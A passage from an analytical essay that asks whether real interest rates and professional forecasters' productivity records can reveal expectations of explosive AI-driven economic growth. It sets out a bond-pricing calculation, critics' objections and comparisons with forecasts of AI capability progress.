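where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1% and θ of one, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. An expected catastrophe would also raise rates, since saving for a future one may not live to see makes little sense. The three authors concluded that low rates meant markets expected neither outcome within about 30 years.

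The test is weaker if investors consider explosive growth possible but unlikely. Suppose consumption will grow by 2% a year for 30 years, except that there is some chance of one decade at 30%. The same equation, applied to a 30-year bond, gives these rates:

| Chance of an explosive decade | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 11.1% |

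A 20% chance of explosive growth adds only 0.7 percentage points to interest rates because a bond is most valuable in futures where its owner is relatively poor, which are the ones without explosive growth. Government borrowing or a change in central-bank policy can easily move rates by that much.

US 30-year inflation-protected bonds yielded about 2.5% in late 2025. Kishor reports in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* that professional forecasters' expectations for the real return on ten-year bonds rose from about 1.0% in 2023 to 1.7% in early 2026. These rates are inconsistent with near-certainty about explosive growth, but they are consistent with either a 10% chance of it or no chance.

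Critics raise several other objections:

- Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, in order to own some of the capital that replaces them, which would push rates down.
- The investors who set prices may not have thought seriously about AI. Those who have can bet against long-term bonds, but they might lose money for years before others come to agree.
- If AI creates valuable new products, extra consumption may not lose its value as quickly as the equation assumes.

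The historical link between growth and real interest rates is also unreliable. Kishor found that before 2010, forecasters who expected faster productivity growth tended to expect lower real rates, the opposite of what theory predicts. The correlation became positive only after 2011. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On the standard theory, this would mean that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes less likely.

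### Forecasters' records

Professional forecasters missed the last productivity boom. Every year from 1992 to 1998, the median respondent in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, expected productivity to grow by 1.5% a year over the next decade. It actually grew by 2.1–2.7%. Kishor shows that they made the opposite mistake soon afterwards:

| Survey | Ten-year forecast, per year | What happened |
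|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 1.5% | 2.1–2.7% |
| 2004 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 1.3% | Growth of 2.1% in the latest year |
| Early 2026 | 1.8% | Not yet known |

The first mistake came partly from poor data. In early 1997, official figures put productivity growth over the previous ten years at just 0.7% a year, so a forecast of 1.5% looked optimistic. Statisticians first estimated 1996 productivity growth at 0.8%, then raised the estimate to 2.7% over several years, partly because they began to count software as investment. The Congressional Budget Office more than doubled its ten-year forecast between 1997 and 2001, once it had the revised figures.

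The forecasters generally followed the recent past and missed turning points. In the first survey after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, they lowered their forecast, and they didn't begin to raise it until a year later. Their current forecast of 1.8% is therefore poor evidence against a large effect from AI, since they would probably have given a similar forecast early in one. It isn't evidence for a large effect either, since they have also been too optimistic, as in 2004, when they expected a technology boom to continue just as it was ending.

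Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. CivAI found that several leading models reached a given task length one to three months earlier than METR's trend implied. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR later estimated a factor of about two. Mowshowitz also puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extreme.

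Success at predicting AI capability doesn't carry over to predicting economic growth. Cotra's method gave useful warning that AI would improve quickly, but it contains no model of the economy. GATE includes one, and its default run has world output growing by 23% in 2027, which would require the largest acceleration in economic history to begin within weeks. Most other explosive-growth forecasts concern later decades or depend on AI that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can score them. The economists' ten-year forecasts from 2024 have eight years left.
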